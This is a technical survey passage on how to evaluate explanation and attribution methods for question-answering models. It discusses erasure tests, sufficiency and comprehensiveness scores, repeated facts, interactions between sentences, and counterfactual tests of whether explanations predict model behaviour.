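Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, annotated passages so that researchers can remove the support for particular answers. Their dataset, OneStopQA, has 486 multiple-choice questions about paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles, with each paragraph written at three levels of difficulty. For each question, they marked a critical span, which contains the information needed for the right answer, and a distractor span, which one wrong answer refers to. A second wrong answer is based on a misreading of the critical span, and the third has no support in the paragraph.

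The table shows how often RoBERTa chose each answer, in percent.

| Text shown with the question | Right answer | Misreading | Distractor's answer | Unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paragraph | 86.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Only the critical span | 87.3 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| All but the distractor span | 87.2 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| All but the critical span | 41.1 | 20.6 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
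| No paragraph | 37.2 | 19.0 | 19.9 | 23.9 |

The critical span averages 38 words, about 30% of a paragraph, and seems to contain nearly everything RoBERTa needs. Given only the rest of the paragraph, the model scores just 3.9 points higher than it does without any text.

Removing the distractor span makes the model less likely to choose the distractor's answer, so an erasure method might well give that span a negative score. The effect on accuracy is small, however, at 1.2 points, or fewer than 20 of the 1,458 question-paragraph pairs. The distractor's effect also depends on the question. When Berzak and colleagues withheld the question but showed the whole paragraph, RoBERTa chose the distractor's answer 13.3% of the time instead of 3.0%.

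Berzak and colleagues retrained RoBERTa for each condition, so the table's rows come from different models. Like Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, the table therefore doesn't show how removing a span affects a model trained on whole paragraphs.

Retraining might also explain why RoBERTa chose the distractor's answer less often without the critical span (14.9%) than with no paragraph at all (19.9%), even though removing only the critical span leaves the distractor's evidence in place. Berzak and colleagues leave this result for future work. A model trained without critical spans may learn that answers supported by the remaining text are usually wrong.

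Berzak and colleagues tested people only with the whole paragraph or without it, so we cannot tell from the study whether people depend on the spans in the same way. Crowdworkers scored 80.7% with the paragraph and about 32% without it, and participants in a laboratory scored 95.3% with it. Without the paragraph, crowdworkers and RoBERTa both guessed right on 12% of the questions, as we would expect if their successes were unrelated (0.32 × 0.372 ≈ 0.12), so they probably relied on different cues.

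In an earlier study, *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues (2018) trained models to answer questions about film plots. Each question had five answer options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. When the researchers deleted the plot sentence that a model gave the most attention, without retraining the model, accuracy fell from 82.58% to 32.07% for a group of convolutional networks voting together, and from 84.37% to 32.17% for a group of recurrent ones.

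Blohm and colleagues found that some answers stayed the same after the deletion because other sentences contained useful information. Another possible reason is that the deletion sometimes left the clue in place. Among questions that the convolutional networks answered correctly, the sentence that annotators had marked as the clue received the most attention in only 81% of cases. The answer options may also hint at the correct answer, as they do in OneStopQA. Testing the models without the plot would show how much the options help.

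One of the researchers tried 20 questions with the answer sentence missing and got 11 right, nine of them by piecing together information from elsewhere in the plot. The sample is tiny and the work was slow, but it shows that a person can answer without a sentence that a model needs. Adding text can matter too. Ten added words, chosen mostly to resemble the question and the wrong answers, cut the convolutional networks' accuracy from 76.87% to 13.61%, even though the whole plot was still there.

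### Facts that appear more than once

Long documents often state the same fact more than once. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked a sample of questions from a benchmark of long PDFs and found that for 19.5% of them, a required fact also appeared outside the annotated evidence. For example, a report might give a number in a chart and repeat it in the summary.

They then gave four models six pages at a time and covered either the annotated region or every copy of the fact they had found. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that stayed correct.

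| Model | Fact stated once, region covered | Fact repeated, region covered | Fact repeated, all copies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.7 | 86.2 | 31.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 20.4 | 76.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3 | 93.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 11.4 | 76.0 | 20.0 |

For repeated facts, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the annotated region was removed but not when all the copies were. A leave-one-out test would give these regions a low score, even though the models depended on the facts in them. The percentages are rough because each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers about repeated facts, on questions that Yuan and colleagues had selected. Some facts also remained visible in a figure or a logo, which helps explain why some answers stayed correct even after all the copies were removed.

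Yuan and colleagues distinguish between covering one region, which tests whether the model depends on that region, and covering every copy of a fact, which tests whether it depends on the fact. Neither test can identify which copy the model used. If a model would give the same answer from the chart or the summary, no combination of removals will show which one it used.

They also tried ContextCite, which removes random parts of the context many times and fits a linear model to the results. When a fact had copies, the annotated block received about a third of the score that an unrepeated block would get, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The copies together received about as much as one unrepeated block. Shapley values behave similarly, giving each of $m$ interchangeable copies $1/m$ of the credit. A fact that a document repeats many times can therefore rank low even if the answer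 depends on it entirely.

The obvious remedy is to find the copies and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model look for copies automatically. Covering what it found reduced survival to 32–38% in the three models they compared, while covering the annotated copies reduced it to 20–24%. Covering every block that contained the same number or phrase worked at least as well, but it hid three times as much of the page. Numbers such as "41%" often recur with unrelated meanings.

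A language model's memory can hold another copy of a fact in the passage, which an experimenter cannot erase. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original fact, they concluded that it had answered from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model.

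Leave-one-out scores were poor at identifying claims the model made from memory. Abbas and colleagues measured an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random claim from memory and a random claim from the passages in the right order. The poor result is not surprising, because a small drop after removing a passage could mean either that the model remembered the fact or that another passage contained it.

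Increasing the number of retrieved passages from one to ten made no clear difference to how often the model answered from memory. But increasing the number of worked examples in the prompt from none to four raised the rate from 5.4% to 12.6%. An analyst who studies only the passages would miss the effect of these examples, which are also part of the surrounding text.

### Sentences that work together

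Detecting joint need requires removing sentences in combination. With $a$ and $b$ equal to 1 when sentences A and B are visible and 0 when they are not, the invented probabilities for the version that needs both sentences are

$$f=0.10+0.05a+0.05b+0.70ab$$

and for the version in which either is enough they are

$$f=0.10+0.78a+0.78b-0.76ab$$

A method that gives each sentence one score has no $ab$ term. Fitting this kind of additive model to the four possible combinations gives both sentences a slope of 0.40 in both versions, the same as their Shapley values. The additive model explains only about 70% of the variation, and running the reading comprehension model more times cannot improve the fit.

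In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find the important combination terms without trying them all. A text of 128 sentences has 341,376 three-way combinations alone. The method assumes that only a few combinations matter and chooses which parts to remove so that it can identify those few. They tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several Wikipedia articles, and on DROP, whose questions require operations such as counting and adding. On long inputs from both datasets, it predicted the models' outputs for randomly masked text better than methods that give each part a single score.

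In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way combination was exactly the three sentences annotators had marked as necessary. This single example is encouraging, but agreement with annotators is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs roughly tenfold by assuming that important combinations usually contain smaller important ones. With more runs, additive scores stopped improving while the ProxySPEX method kept improving, as the two-sentence example would lead us to expect. The assumption could fail when neither sentence has any effect without the other, although in the example above each has a small effect of its own.

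For 128 sentences, the sample sizes that Butler and colleagues tested still work out to between 1,792 and 7,168 model runs, compared with 129 for leave-one-out. Random masks also hide about half the sentences on average, so a fit to these runs may describe the model's behaviour on half-empty documents better than on the full document.

Attribution may also get harder as questions require more steps, even for methods that don't remove text. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) uses a model's attention to trace answers to the context. On HotpotQA with Llama-3-8B, the method's F1 fell from 0.59 on one-step questions to 0.43 on five-step ones. The decline was uneven and the groups differed in size, so these figures are only a rough guide.

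### Larger units and shorter passages

Choosing a larger unit sometimes solves the problem, but the same problem can also occur between larger units. If sentences A and B form one paragraph, removing the paragraph lowers the probability by 0.80 in both versions. This correctly shows that the paragraph matters, but not whether the model needs all of it. If the sentences are in different paragraphs, the paragraph scores are 0.02 and 0.75, the same as the sentence scores. Larger units would often not have helped Yuan and colleagues, because 56 of the 59 repeated facts in their masking experiment had a copy on another page.

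Testing units smaller than a sentence can show which of its words matter. Blohm and colleagues replaced the most attended words of the most attended sentence with random ones. Replacing one word already had a large effect, and replacing ten or more reduced accuracy to about 30%, roughly the same as deleting the sentence. Word scores, like sentence scores, shouldn't be added up.

The size of the output unit also matters. Abbas and colleagues compared a model's predictions with and without the retrieved passages. Measuring the difference at the disputed word distinguished claims the model made from memory from those it took from the passages, with an average AUROC of 0.79. Measuring it over the whole sentence gave 0.67 to 0.70, presumably because most words in a sentence have little to do with the disputed fact.

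Shortening the passage before explaining an answer saves computing time, but can completely change which sentences look important. Suppose an analyst cuts sentence B and then scores sentence A. A's leave-one-out score rises from 0.02 to 0.78 if either sentence alone was enough for the answer, and falls from 0.75 to 0.05 if both were necessary. In the first case, the model gives the same answer with almost the same confidence after the cut, so checking that the answer is unchanged would not reveal the problem.

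Benchmarks can contain the same distortion. DocAttriBench tests whether methods find the evidence for an answer on a single page of a document. Its creators identified the evidence by covering parts of the page one at a time and filtered out ambiguous cases. Yuan and colleagues found that it included 78 of 115 questions whose facts appeared once in the document, but only 11 of 30 whose facts appeared more than once. They could not confirm that the filter caused the gap. Either way, a method can do well on this benchmark without often handling repeated evidence.

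## Do removal-based scores measure faithfulness?

Most benchmarks also score explanations by removing text, usually with sufficiency and comprehensiveness. These scores measure only how a model's output changes when particular words are removed. That alone doesn't justify treating a better score as evidence that an explanation method is more faithful, as researchers often do.

### ERASER's two reading tasks

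DeYoung and colleagues applied both measures to MultiRC, whose passages have about 300 tokens, and to BoolQ. For BoolQ, they used the Wikipedia articles that the passages came from, which average 3,583 tokens. These articles were too long for BERT, so the researchers used an older recurrent network.

The scores below are averages over five removal sizes, from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens, or about 3, 15, 30, 61 and 152 tokens in a typical MultiRC passage. Each size counts equally, although deleting half a passage does much more than remove evidence, as Pham and colleagues' accuracy figures showed.

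| Source of the word scores | MultiRC, comprehensiveness | MultiRC, sufficiency | BoolQ, comprehensiveness | BoolQ, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| Gradients | 0.077 | 0.064 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| LIME | 0.213 | −0.079 | 0.028 | −0.154 |
| Random | 0.029 | 0.081 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

LIME has the best score in every column. On BoolQ, however, no method has a comprehensiveness above 0.028, and attention and gradients have worse sufficiency than random scores. The network's F1 on these yes/no questions was only 0.471, so it had probably learned little from the articles. If so, removing words would have little effect on its predictions. DeYoung and colleagues also found that methods differ only marginally when the model is bad at its task. They called their ranking a "results board" instead of a leaderboard because they didn't want to favour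 any one measure.

### When the two scores disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose sentences A and B each say where the Broncos practised, and sentence C says that the passage is about the week before the Super Bowl. To use invented probabilities, the model gives the answer 0.90 when all three sentences are visible. A scores better on sufficiency, because the answer has probability 0.60 with only A visible and 0.20 with only C. C scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing C lowers the probability to 0.62, while removing A lowers it only to 0.88.

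| Highlighted sentence | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.28 |

Sentence A scores highest on sufficiency and sentence C on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because a highlight is ambiguous. It may mean that the answer depends on the highlighted words, or that those words are enough to support it. They think the explanation's purpose should determine which claim to test. For example, someone who wants to know whether deleting a sentence would change the answer needs comprehensiveness, and someone who wants a short excerpt that supports the same answer needs sufficiency.

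### A search for good scores finds them

A method that tries many sets of words and returns the one with the best sufficiency will do well on a test of sufficiency, so the test is circular. For example, one of the methods Hase and colleagues compared was random search, which draws random sets of words of the permitted size, runs the model on each, and returns the set with the best score.

Every method was limited to the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000 per explanation. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons across five datasets, with and without counterfactual training. The largest gap was 21.5 points. Some of the wins were tiny, such as −5.97 against −5.90 on MultiRC after counterfactual training, but it is still surprising that random search did so well.

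LIME's loss to random search is less surprising given how many sets random search tries. If only one in 200 random sets preserves the model's answer, 1,000 draws have a $1-0.995^{1000}$, or about 99.3%, chance of including at least one such set. LIME uses its runs to fit a linear model and never checks whether its final selection scores well. The result is therefore weak evidence of which method is more faithful.

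LIME did better on comprehensiveness, beating random search in 7 of the 10 comparisons. This may be because a random set must include most of the evidence to lower the model's confidence, whereas many different sets can leave enough evidence to preserve it.

Choosing between existing methods can also introduce circularity. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) compute several sets of word scores for each example, mask the top words from each set, and keep the selection that changes the model's output most. They then evaluate the chosen words partly by comprehensiveness. If the change is measured as the fall in the predicted label's probability, and all selections have the same length, the chosen selection by definition has at least as high a comprehensiveness as the others. Chrysostomou and Aletras mainly used a different measure of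 change, but it usually leads to the same choice. Their significant gains in comprehensiveness on all four datasets, including MultiRC, were therefore almost guaranteed. Their sufficiency results are more informative because sufficiency was not used to choose the words. The chosen words were significantly more sufficient in 18 of 24 comparisons.

Other tests have the same weakness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that checks whether the scores for all parts of an input add up to the total change in output. Methods that guarantee this sum pass automatically. Shapley values pass both on the version of the Broncos passage where either sentence is enough and on the version where both are necessary, although they give the same scores in each.

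Removal tests remain common. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that a new method wins all 40 faithfulness tests, and concludes that the method better captures the models' causal reasoning. The tests combine two measures, two models, two datasets and five underlying attribution methods. Both measures assume that removing high-scoring text should make the original output less probable, so the 40 wins are evidence of the same kind of success in different settings.

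### What the scores do establish

Hase and colleagues reasonably defend these measures by arguing that a removal does cause the change in output that follows it. A search is the right way to find the ten words that best preserve a model's answer, and the sufficiency score measures how well the search succeeded. They recommend optimising both measures directly, provided the model has had counterfactual training.

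A removal-based score applies only to one set of words, one removal method and one output. It doesn't show that the model used those words when it processed the full passage, or that it didn't use the others. Inferring that the other words weren't used is a mistake that De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias. Different runs of random search may also return different words with nearly the same score, so the score doesn't justify choosing one set as the explanation.

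### Comparing with an empty input

Researchers have proposed several fixes for different problems with removal-based scores. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) note that a model may favour one label even when it receives no text. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.80 with the full passage and 0.70 with no input, almost any highlight will look sufficient.

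Their repair divides each score by the total effect of the text. Write $f(y\mid\varnothing)$ for the probability with an empty input. Apart from limits that keep both scores between 0 and 1, the normalised versions are

$$\text{normalised sufficiency}=\frac{f(y\mid r)-f(y\mid\varnothing)}{f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid\varnothing)}$$

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness}=\frac{f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x\setminus r)}{f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid\varnothing)}$$

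Higher is now better for both scores. In the example, a highlight that gives "true" a probability of 0.72 has an ordinary sufficiency of 0.08, which looks good, but a normalised score of only 0.02/0.10 = 0.20, because most of the model's confidence didn't depend on the text.

Carton and colleagues tested the idea on highlights made by people. One dataset contains Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, and annotators highlighted little or nothing in the harmless ones. RoBERTa also labelled an empty input harmless, so these nearly empty highlights appeared highly sufficient. Normalisation sharply lowered their scores. It also removed most of the difference in comprehensiveness between the two labels on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. On MultiRC, highlights were still more comprehensive for "false" than for "true" after normalisation, so the model's default preference cannot explain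 that difference.

For any single example, though, normalising only shifts and rescales the scores, so the ranking of explanations stays the same, except for ties that the limits create. Averages over many examples can change, because normalising gives more weight to examples in which the text had little total effect. Normalising makes models and labels easier to compare, but a method that searches for the best raw score still ranks first.

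Normalisation also doesn't transfer easily to span selection. Deleting the whole passage leaves no span to choose, so the answer's probability is zero and normalising only divides by $f(y\mid x)$. Filling the passage with placeholders avoids this, but then every score depends on the model's response to a very strange input.

The scores of human highlights also depend on the model. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the same highlights kept changing as training continued. When Carton and colleagues showed RoBERTa only the human highlights on MultiRC, its accuracy rose, but its confidence in its original predictions fell by 0.15 on average. Confidence in the original prediction can fall even when the highlights contain the useful evidence, because that prediction may have been wrong.

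A further check is to remove random words from a highlight and see how quickly each score falls. On MultiRC, sufficiency fell quickly but comprehensiveness fell slowly. When a highlight lost a few words, the remaining words no longer supported the answer, and returning the lost words to the rest of the passage did not restore that support. This fits a dataset whose questions require combining several sentences. A single sufficiency score would not reveal this pattern.

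### Retraining on the remaining text

Hooker and colleagues' test removes the top-scoring words from the training data as well, then retrains the model and measures its accuracy. This requires a new model for each combination of explanation method and amount of text removed. With DeYoung and colleagues' four sets of scores and five amounts of text, the test would require 20 new models per dataset, not counting repeats from different random starts.

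The new models are trained on passages with missing words, but their accuracy measures whether the removed words contained information that the remaining words could not supply, not whether the original model relied on them. Suppose passages often state the answer twice, and the original model relies only on the first statement. A correct explanation highlights that statement. After its removal, the new model learns to use the second one and is still accurate, so the correct explanation gets a poor score.

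Hase and colleagues add that the test evaluates a large set of explanations at once and cannot judge the explanation of a single answer. A new classifier may also be able to predict the label from the gaps. If a method tends to remove names when the original model predicts "true" and verbs when it predicts "false", the classifier could learn to use the kind of word missing. Its accuracy would then stay high even if the removed words were important.

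### Training only on the extracted text

FRESH, a procedure from Jain and colleagues (2020), keeps the top-scoring words instead of removing them, and trains a new classifier on only those words. The new classifier cannot have used the rest of the text, so researchers often call such systems faithful by construction. DeYoung and colleagues took the same view of the ERASER systems that select text before predicting from it, and for those systems reported only how well the selections agreed with people's.

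The guarantee covers only the new classifier, not how it uses individual words within the extract. If the extract is "Stanford University", a new span-selecting model can answer correctly, but this doesn't show how the original model chose between the places in the passage, because the original model's decision was already used to choose the extract.

FRESH and erasure gave quite different results in *Enjoy the Salience* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021). Chrysostomou and Aletras trained RoBERTa on MultiRC with an additional objective that pulled its attention towards words chosen by a keyword extractor. With ordinary training, they had to remove 40% of the tokens on average, in order of attention, before the prediction changed, which is barely better than the 44% for random removal. With the additional objective, they had to remove only 19%.

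However, the large gain in the erasure test disappeared when new classifiers were trained on the top 20% of tokens. Both versions reached an F1 of 0.75, as did a control with uniform keyword scores, while RoBERTa scored 0.76 with the full text. FRESH may be too insensitive to show a difference here, because several different extracts can contain enough information to do the task. But the erasure test compares two different models, and a model that changes its prediction more easily after any removal would need fewer removals even if its explanations were no better. Removing random words from both models' inputs would help to show whether the gain came from better explanations or from a model that is more sensitive to any removal.

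### Changing the prediction with a small edit

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, make small edits to a text until the model changes its prediction, then compare the explanations before and after. This final comparison does not use removal. They argue that a model that gives a different output must have reasoned differently, so a faithful explanation should also change. They call the size of the change in the explanation adversarial sensitivity, and treat it as a necessary but not sufficient test of faithfulness.

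The edits replace words with similar ones, alter characters, or change details such as names and numbers. If $\tau$ is the correlation between the two rankings of words, the distance between the explanations is

$$d=1-\frac{\tau+1}{2}$$

It is 0 for identical rankings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for a complete reversal. The table gives some of the results for BERT on film reviews.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Distance after word replacements |
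|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gradients | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Gradients multiplied by the input | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.53 |

Plain gradients beat gradients multiplied by the input on comprehensiveness but score far lower on adversarial sensitivity. Adversarial sensitivity therefore measures something different from comprehensiveness, but it is doubtful whether it measures faithfulness. An explanation made of random numbers would score about 0.5 on it, well above plain gradients. Integrated gradients scored between 0.50 and 0.58 for every model, dataset and type of edit, which is close to the random score.

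A high distance can also come from the change of label alone. With two labels, the probability of "negative" is one minus the probability of "positive", so a word's leave-one-out score for one label is its score for the other with the sign reversed. Suppose an edit is just enough to change the predicted label, and every word still affects the probabilities as before. An explanation of the new prediction would reverse the whole ranking and get a distance of 1. This may be why Manna and Sett found lower distances for five of the six methods on news articles, where there are more than two labels.

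An experimenter could separate these effects by explaining the same label before and after the edit, and by including edits of similar size that leave the prediction unchanged. The test also isn't fully independent of erasure, because the attack first ranks words by how much removing them affects the prediction, then uses that ranking to choose which ones to replace.

Manna and Sett used three classification datasets and no reading comprehension task. In span selection, a saliency map that highlighted only the selected answer would easily pass their test. If an edit changed the model's answer from "Stanford University" to "San Jose State", the highlighted words would change completely without showing why the model switched.

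### Finding the answer is not explaining it

Extractive datasets seem to offer a simpler test, because annotators have already marked the answer. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* uses 350 SQuAD 2.0 items this way. Llama 3.1-8B wrote a short answer to each question, and the researchers measured how highly each attribution method ranked the annotated answer's tokens in the passage. In a second test, they blocked attention to up to 20% of the passage's tokens, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring ones. They compared the damage by measuring how much of the original response's wording survived.

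| Method | Locating the answer | Removal test |
|---|---|---|
| MACS (the paper's own method) | 0.601 | 0.315 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |

Higher scores are better in both columns. AtMan located the answer about twice as well as Attention Rollout but had no advantage in the removal test, where their confidence intervals overlap. The removal test blocks attention, which might have favoured AtMan because it works by suppressing attention to tokens, but AtMan still scored low.

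The location score puts AtMan at a disadvantage. Several methods produce new word scores for each token the model writes, and the test uses whichever step ranks the annotated answer best. AtMan produces only one set of scores for the whole response, so there are no steps to choose from. For MACS, the best step came before the model started writing the answer in 97.68% of cases. The researchers see this as a sign that the model was retrieving information. The result is evidence about timing, but it doesn't show what led the model to that part of the passage.

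To see the problem with answer location, take an explanation of the Broncos answer that ranks "Broncos" and "practiced" first and second, followed by "Stanford" and "University". A careful reader would find it helpful. The location test measures average precision, which takes the share of correct tokens at each answer token's rank and averages them. Here the answer tokens are third and fourth, so the score is

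$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{3}+\frac{2}{4}\right)\approx 0.42$$

A text search that highlights the model's answer in the passage would score 1. The search needs only that answer, and it would produce the same heat map whether the model matched the team and the verb or simply preferred universities.

The test can also penalise an explanation that faithfully reflects a model's mistake. If the model wrongly answered "San Jose State", a faithful explanation might well highlight that phrase, but the annotated answer would still be "Stanford University".

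Adding a removal test helps only partly, because a model that cannot attend to "Stanford University" will have trouble writing it. A method that finds the answer therefore has an advantage in this test too. A better test of whether the scores identify the evidence for the answer would keep the answer visible and remove only other words. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) similarly argues that when a language model cites a retrieved document, the citation can support a statement even if the cited text did not cause the model to make it.

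### Checking the tests against known reasoning

The most direct way to evaluate a faithfulness test is to give it explanations of a model whose workings are known. Chan and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring how often a test scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, which they call diagnosticity. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends this to explanations written in ordinary language. It edits models to give researchers grounds for treating one explanation as faithful and another as unfaithful. If a model says that Rihanna is not a researcher because she is a singer, a faithful explanation should mention that reason. This avoids judging one removal score by another, but results for written explanations don't establish which test to trust for heat maps over a passage.

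De Cao and colleagues' digit-counting network, which used all the 8s and 1s to decide whether there were more 8s than 1s, allows a small check of this kind. If we assume a network that counts perfectly and is always certain, we can compare two explanations for the sequence 8 3 1 8 5 8 1, one that highlights all five 8s and 1s and one that highlights a single 8.

| Digits the network receives | All 8s and 1s highlighted | One 8 highlighted |
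|---|---|---|
| Only the highlighted digits | three 8s, two 1s: "more" | one 8, no 1s: "more" |
| Everything except the highlighted digits | no 8s, no 1s: "not more" | two 8s, two 1s: "not more" |

Both explanations get perfect scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, even though the second leaves out four of the five digits that the network counts. The network handles sequences of any length up to ten, so unusual inputs do not explain this result. Choosing the shorter explanation to break the tie would mean choosing the wrong one.

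## Can the explanations predict the model's answers to altered passages?

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness could not distinguish the two explanations of the digit-counting network, but changing a digit can. If one of the 8s in 8 3 1 8 5 8 1 becomes a 1, the network counts two 8s and three 1s, and its answer changes from "more" to "not more". The explanation that highlights all five 8s and 1s allows for this change, whereas the one that highlights a single 8 implies that the answer would stay the same if a different 8 were changed.

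In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) test whether explanations of reading comprehension models can predict the models' answers to altered passages. They assume that people who see a highlighted word will expect the answer to depend on it, so a good explanation should help them predict what the model does when that word changes. They want the altered passages to be realistic because nobody clearly knows what to expect from a model given a question missing half its words.

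### From "documentary" to "romance"

The test starts with a hypothesis about the model. In Ye and colleagues' main example, a HotpotQA question asks about two films, and the right answer is "yes" because the passage describes both as documentaries. The researchers hypothesized that a RoBERTa model compares the two descriptions, then wrote three altered passages and ran the model on each.

| First film | Second film | Right answer | Model's answer |
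|---|---|---|---|
| documentary | documentary | yes | yes |
| romance | documentary | no | yes |
| documentary | romance | no | yes |
| romance | romance | no | yes |

The answer never changes, so the hypothesis is false for this question. But integrated gradients and DiffMask gave "documentary" high scores in both places, which would lead most people to expect a change. Ye and colleagues' own method instead assigned most of the importance to interactions with the question. Its heat map looked less plausible but was a better basis for predicting the model's answers.

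To repeat this on many questions, they replace the human reader with a rule. Let $P$ be the words that the alterations change and $s_i$ the score of word $i$ in the explanation of the *original* passage. The rule computes

$$f=\sum_{i\in P}s_i$$

and predicts that the answer will change if $f$ is above a threshold. It never uses the altered passages. The researchers then compare the prediction with what the model did.

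### Three kinds of alteration

Ye and colleagues built 50 sets of passages for yes-no questions like the one about the films. They counted the hypothesis as true if at least one altered passage changed the model's answer, which happened in 52% of the sets. This standard is lenient because a model that switches to a wrong answer also passes. A changed answer shows that the words affect the model's answer, but not that the model compares them.

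Another 50 sets use bridge questions, where the reader has to find one fact to look up another. One question asks what government position a certain woman held, and identifies her only indirectly. The model answered "United States Ambassador". When the researchers added a sentence about Hillary Clinton serving as secretary of state, the answer changed to "United States secretary", so the model apparently had not used the part of the question that identifies the woman. Two of the researchers each wrote one such misleading sentence for every question. Here the rule divides the score of the main part of the question ("what government position…") by the score of the whole question, and a high share predicts that the model will be fooled.

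The remaining 276 sets come from an existing collection of SQuAD passages with misleading sentences added. Each set has at least four of these sentences, and the model passes only if none of them changes its answer. The rule adds up the scores of the names and numbers in the question, such as "Florida" and "Super Bowl", and a high total predicts that the model will pass.

The table gives the percentage of sets for which each method's scores led to the right prediction.

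| Basis of the prediction | Yes-no | Bridge | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| The model's confidence | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP (based on Shapley values) | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| DiffMask | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
| Archipelago (pairs of words) | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Attention attribution (pairs) | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
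| Layer-wise attention attribution (pairs) | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

LIME and SHAP both work by removing text, so erasure does carry some information about how a model responds to realistic changes.

The majority guess is too weak a baseline, however, because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the same sets they were scoring. With 50 sets, some threshold usually looks good by luck. If a method's scores were unrelated to the model's behaviour, the best threshold would still average about 58% accuracy on the yes-no sets, 60% on the bridge sets and 54% on SQuAD. (These averages come from a calculation for randomly ordered scores, not from the paper.) The model's confidence, for example, had an AUROC of 0.498 on the yes-no sets, no better than chance, yet it reached an accuracy of 64%.

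By this standard, the 84% for layer-wise attention attribution is clearly not luck, and the 72% for LIME and SHAP very probably isn't either, but DiffMask's 66% could be. Layer-wise attention attribution's lead is less secure on bridge questions, where it scored 78% and SHAP scored 76%, a difference of one set out of 50. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference on these questions between their method and SHAP, integrated gradients or the older attention attribution.

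### Scores for pairs of words

A reading comprehension model has to match a question to a passage, and a score for a single word doesn't show what the model matched it with. Suppose "practiced" gets a high score in the Broncos passage. The model may have matched it with "practice" in the question, or it may have learned that a place often follows "practiced at". If the question is changed to ask where the Broncos stayed, a model that matches the verbs should change its answer to the Santa Clara Marriott, whereas a model that relies on "practiced at" should still answer Stanford University. A high score for the *pair* "practice" and "practiced" would favour the first possibility.

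Ye and colleagues get their pair scores from attention, which already links every position to every other. Take the attention weights $A_\ell$ in layer $\ell$ and multiply them by a number $\alpha$ that rises from 0 to 1, while the other layers compute their attention as usual. With $F$ for the model's output, the scores are

$$\text{score}(A_\ell)=A_\ell\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A_\ell)}{\partial A_\ell}\,d\alpha$$

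where $\odot$ multiplies the two tables of numbers entry by entry. Adding up the results over all layers gives one score per pair. The older version scales every layer at once. Ye and colleagues suspect that this distorts the gradients, because the attention in higher layers depends on what the lower layers did. Changing one layer at a time raised accuracy on the yes-no sets from 66% to 84%.

They conclude that pair scores suit reading comprehension better than word scores. The table supports this only in part, since the other two pair methods did worse than LIME on the yes-no sets. Archipelago scores a group of words by masking everything else, which leaves a nonsensical input for a task like this. Their rules also discard most of the information specific to pairs. To get $f$, they add up the scores of every pair that includes one of the chosen words, whatever its partner, so a strong link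 between "German" and "Germany" counts the same as an equally strong link between "German" and a comma. The result therefore shows that layer-wise attention scores contain useful information, but not that the information lies in the pairing. A rule that used only the links between the question and the changed words would test that directly.

### Is DiffMask unfaithful, or is the rule wrong for it?

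DiffMask was designed to avoid hindsight bias, so its poor result is a little surprising. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because it selects the words the model needs to keep without grading their importance, and so gives many words high scores. They add that a different rule, or one learned from many altered passages, might make better predictions from its scores.

Suppose DiffMask gives "French" and "German" a score of about 0.95 each (an invented figure) in nearly every example. The total is then about 1.9 whether or not the model depends on them, and a two-word name such as "Walt Disney" gets a higher total just for being longer. No threshold on the total could separate examples where the model depends on these words from examples where it doesn't.

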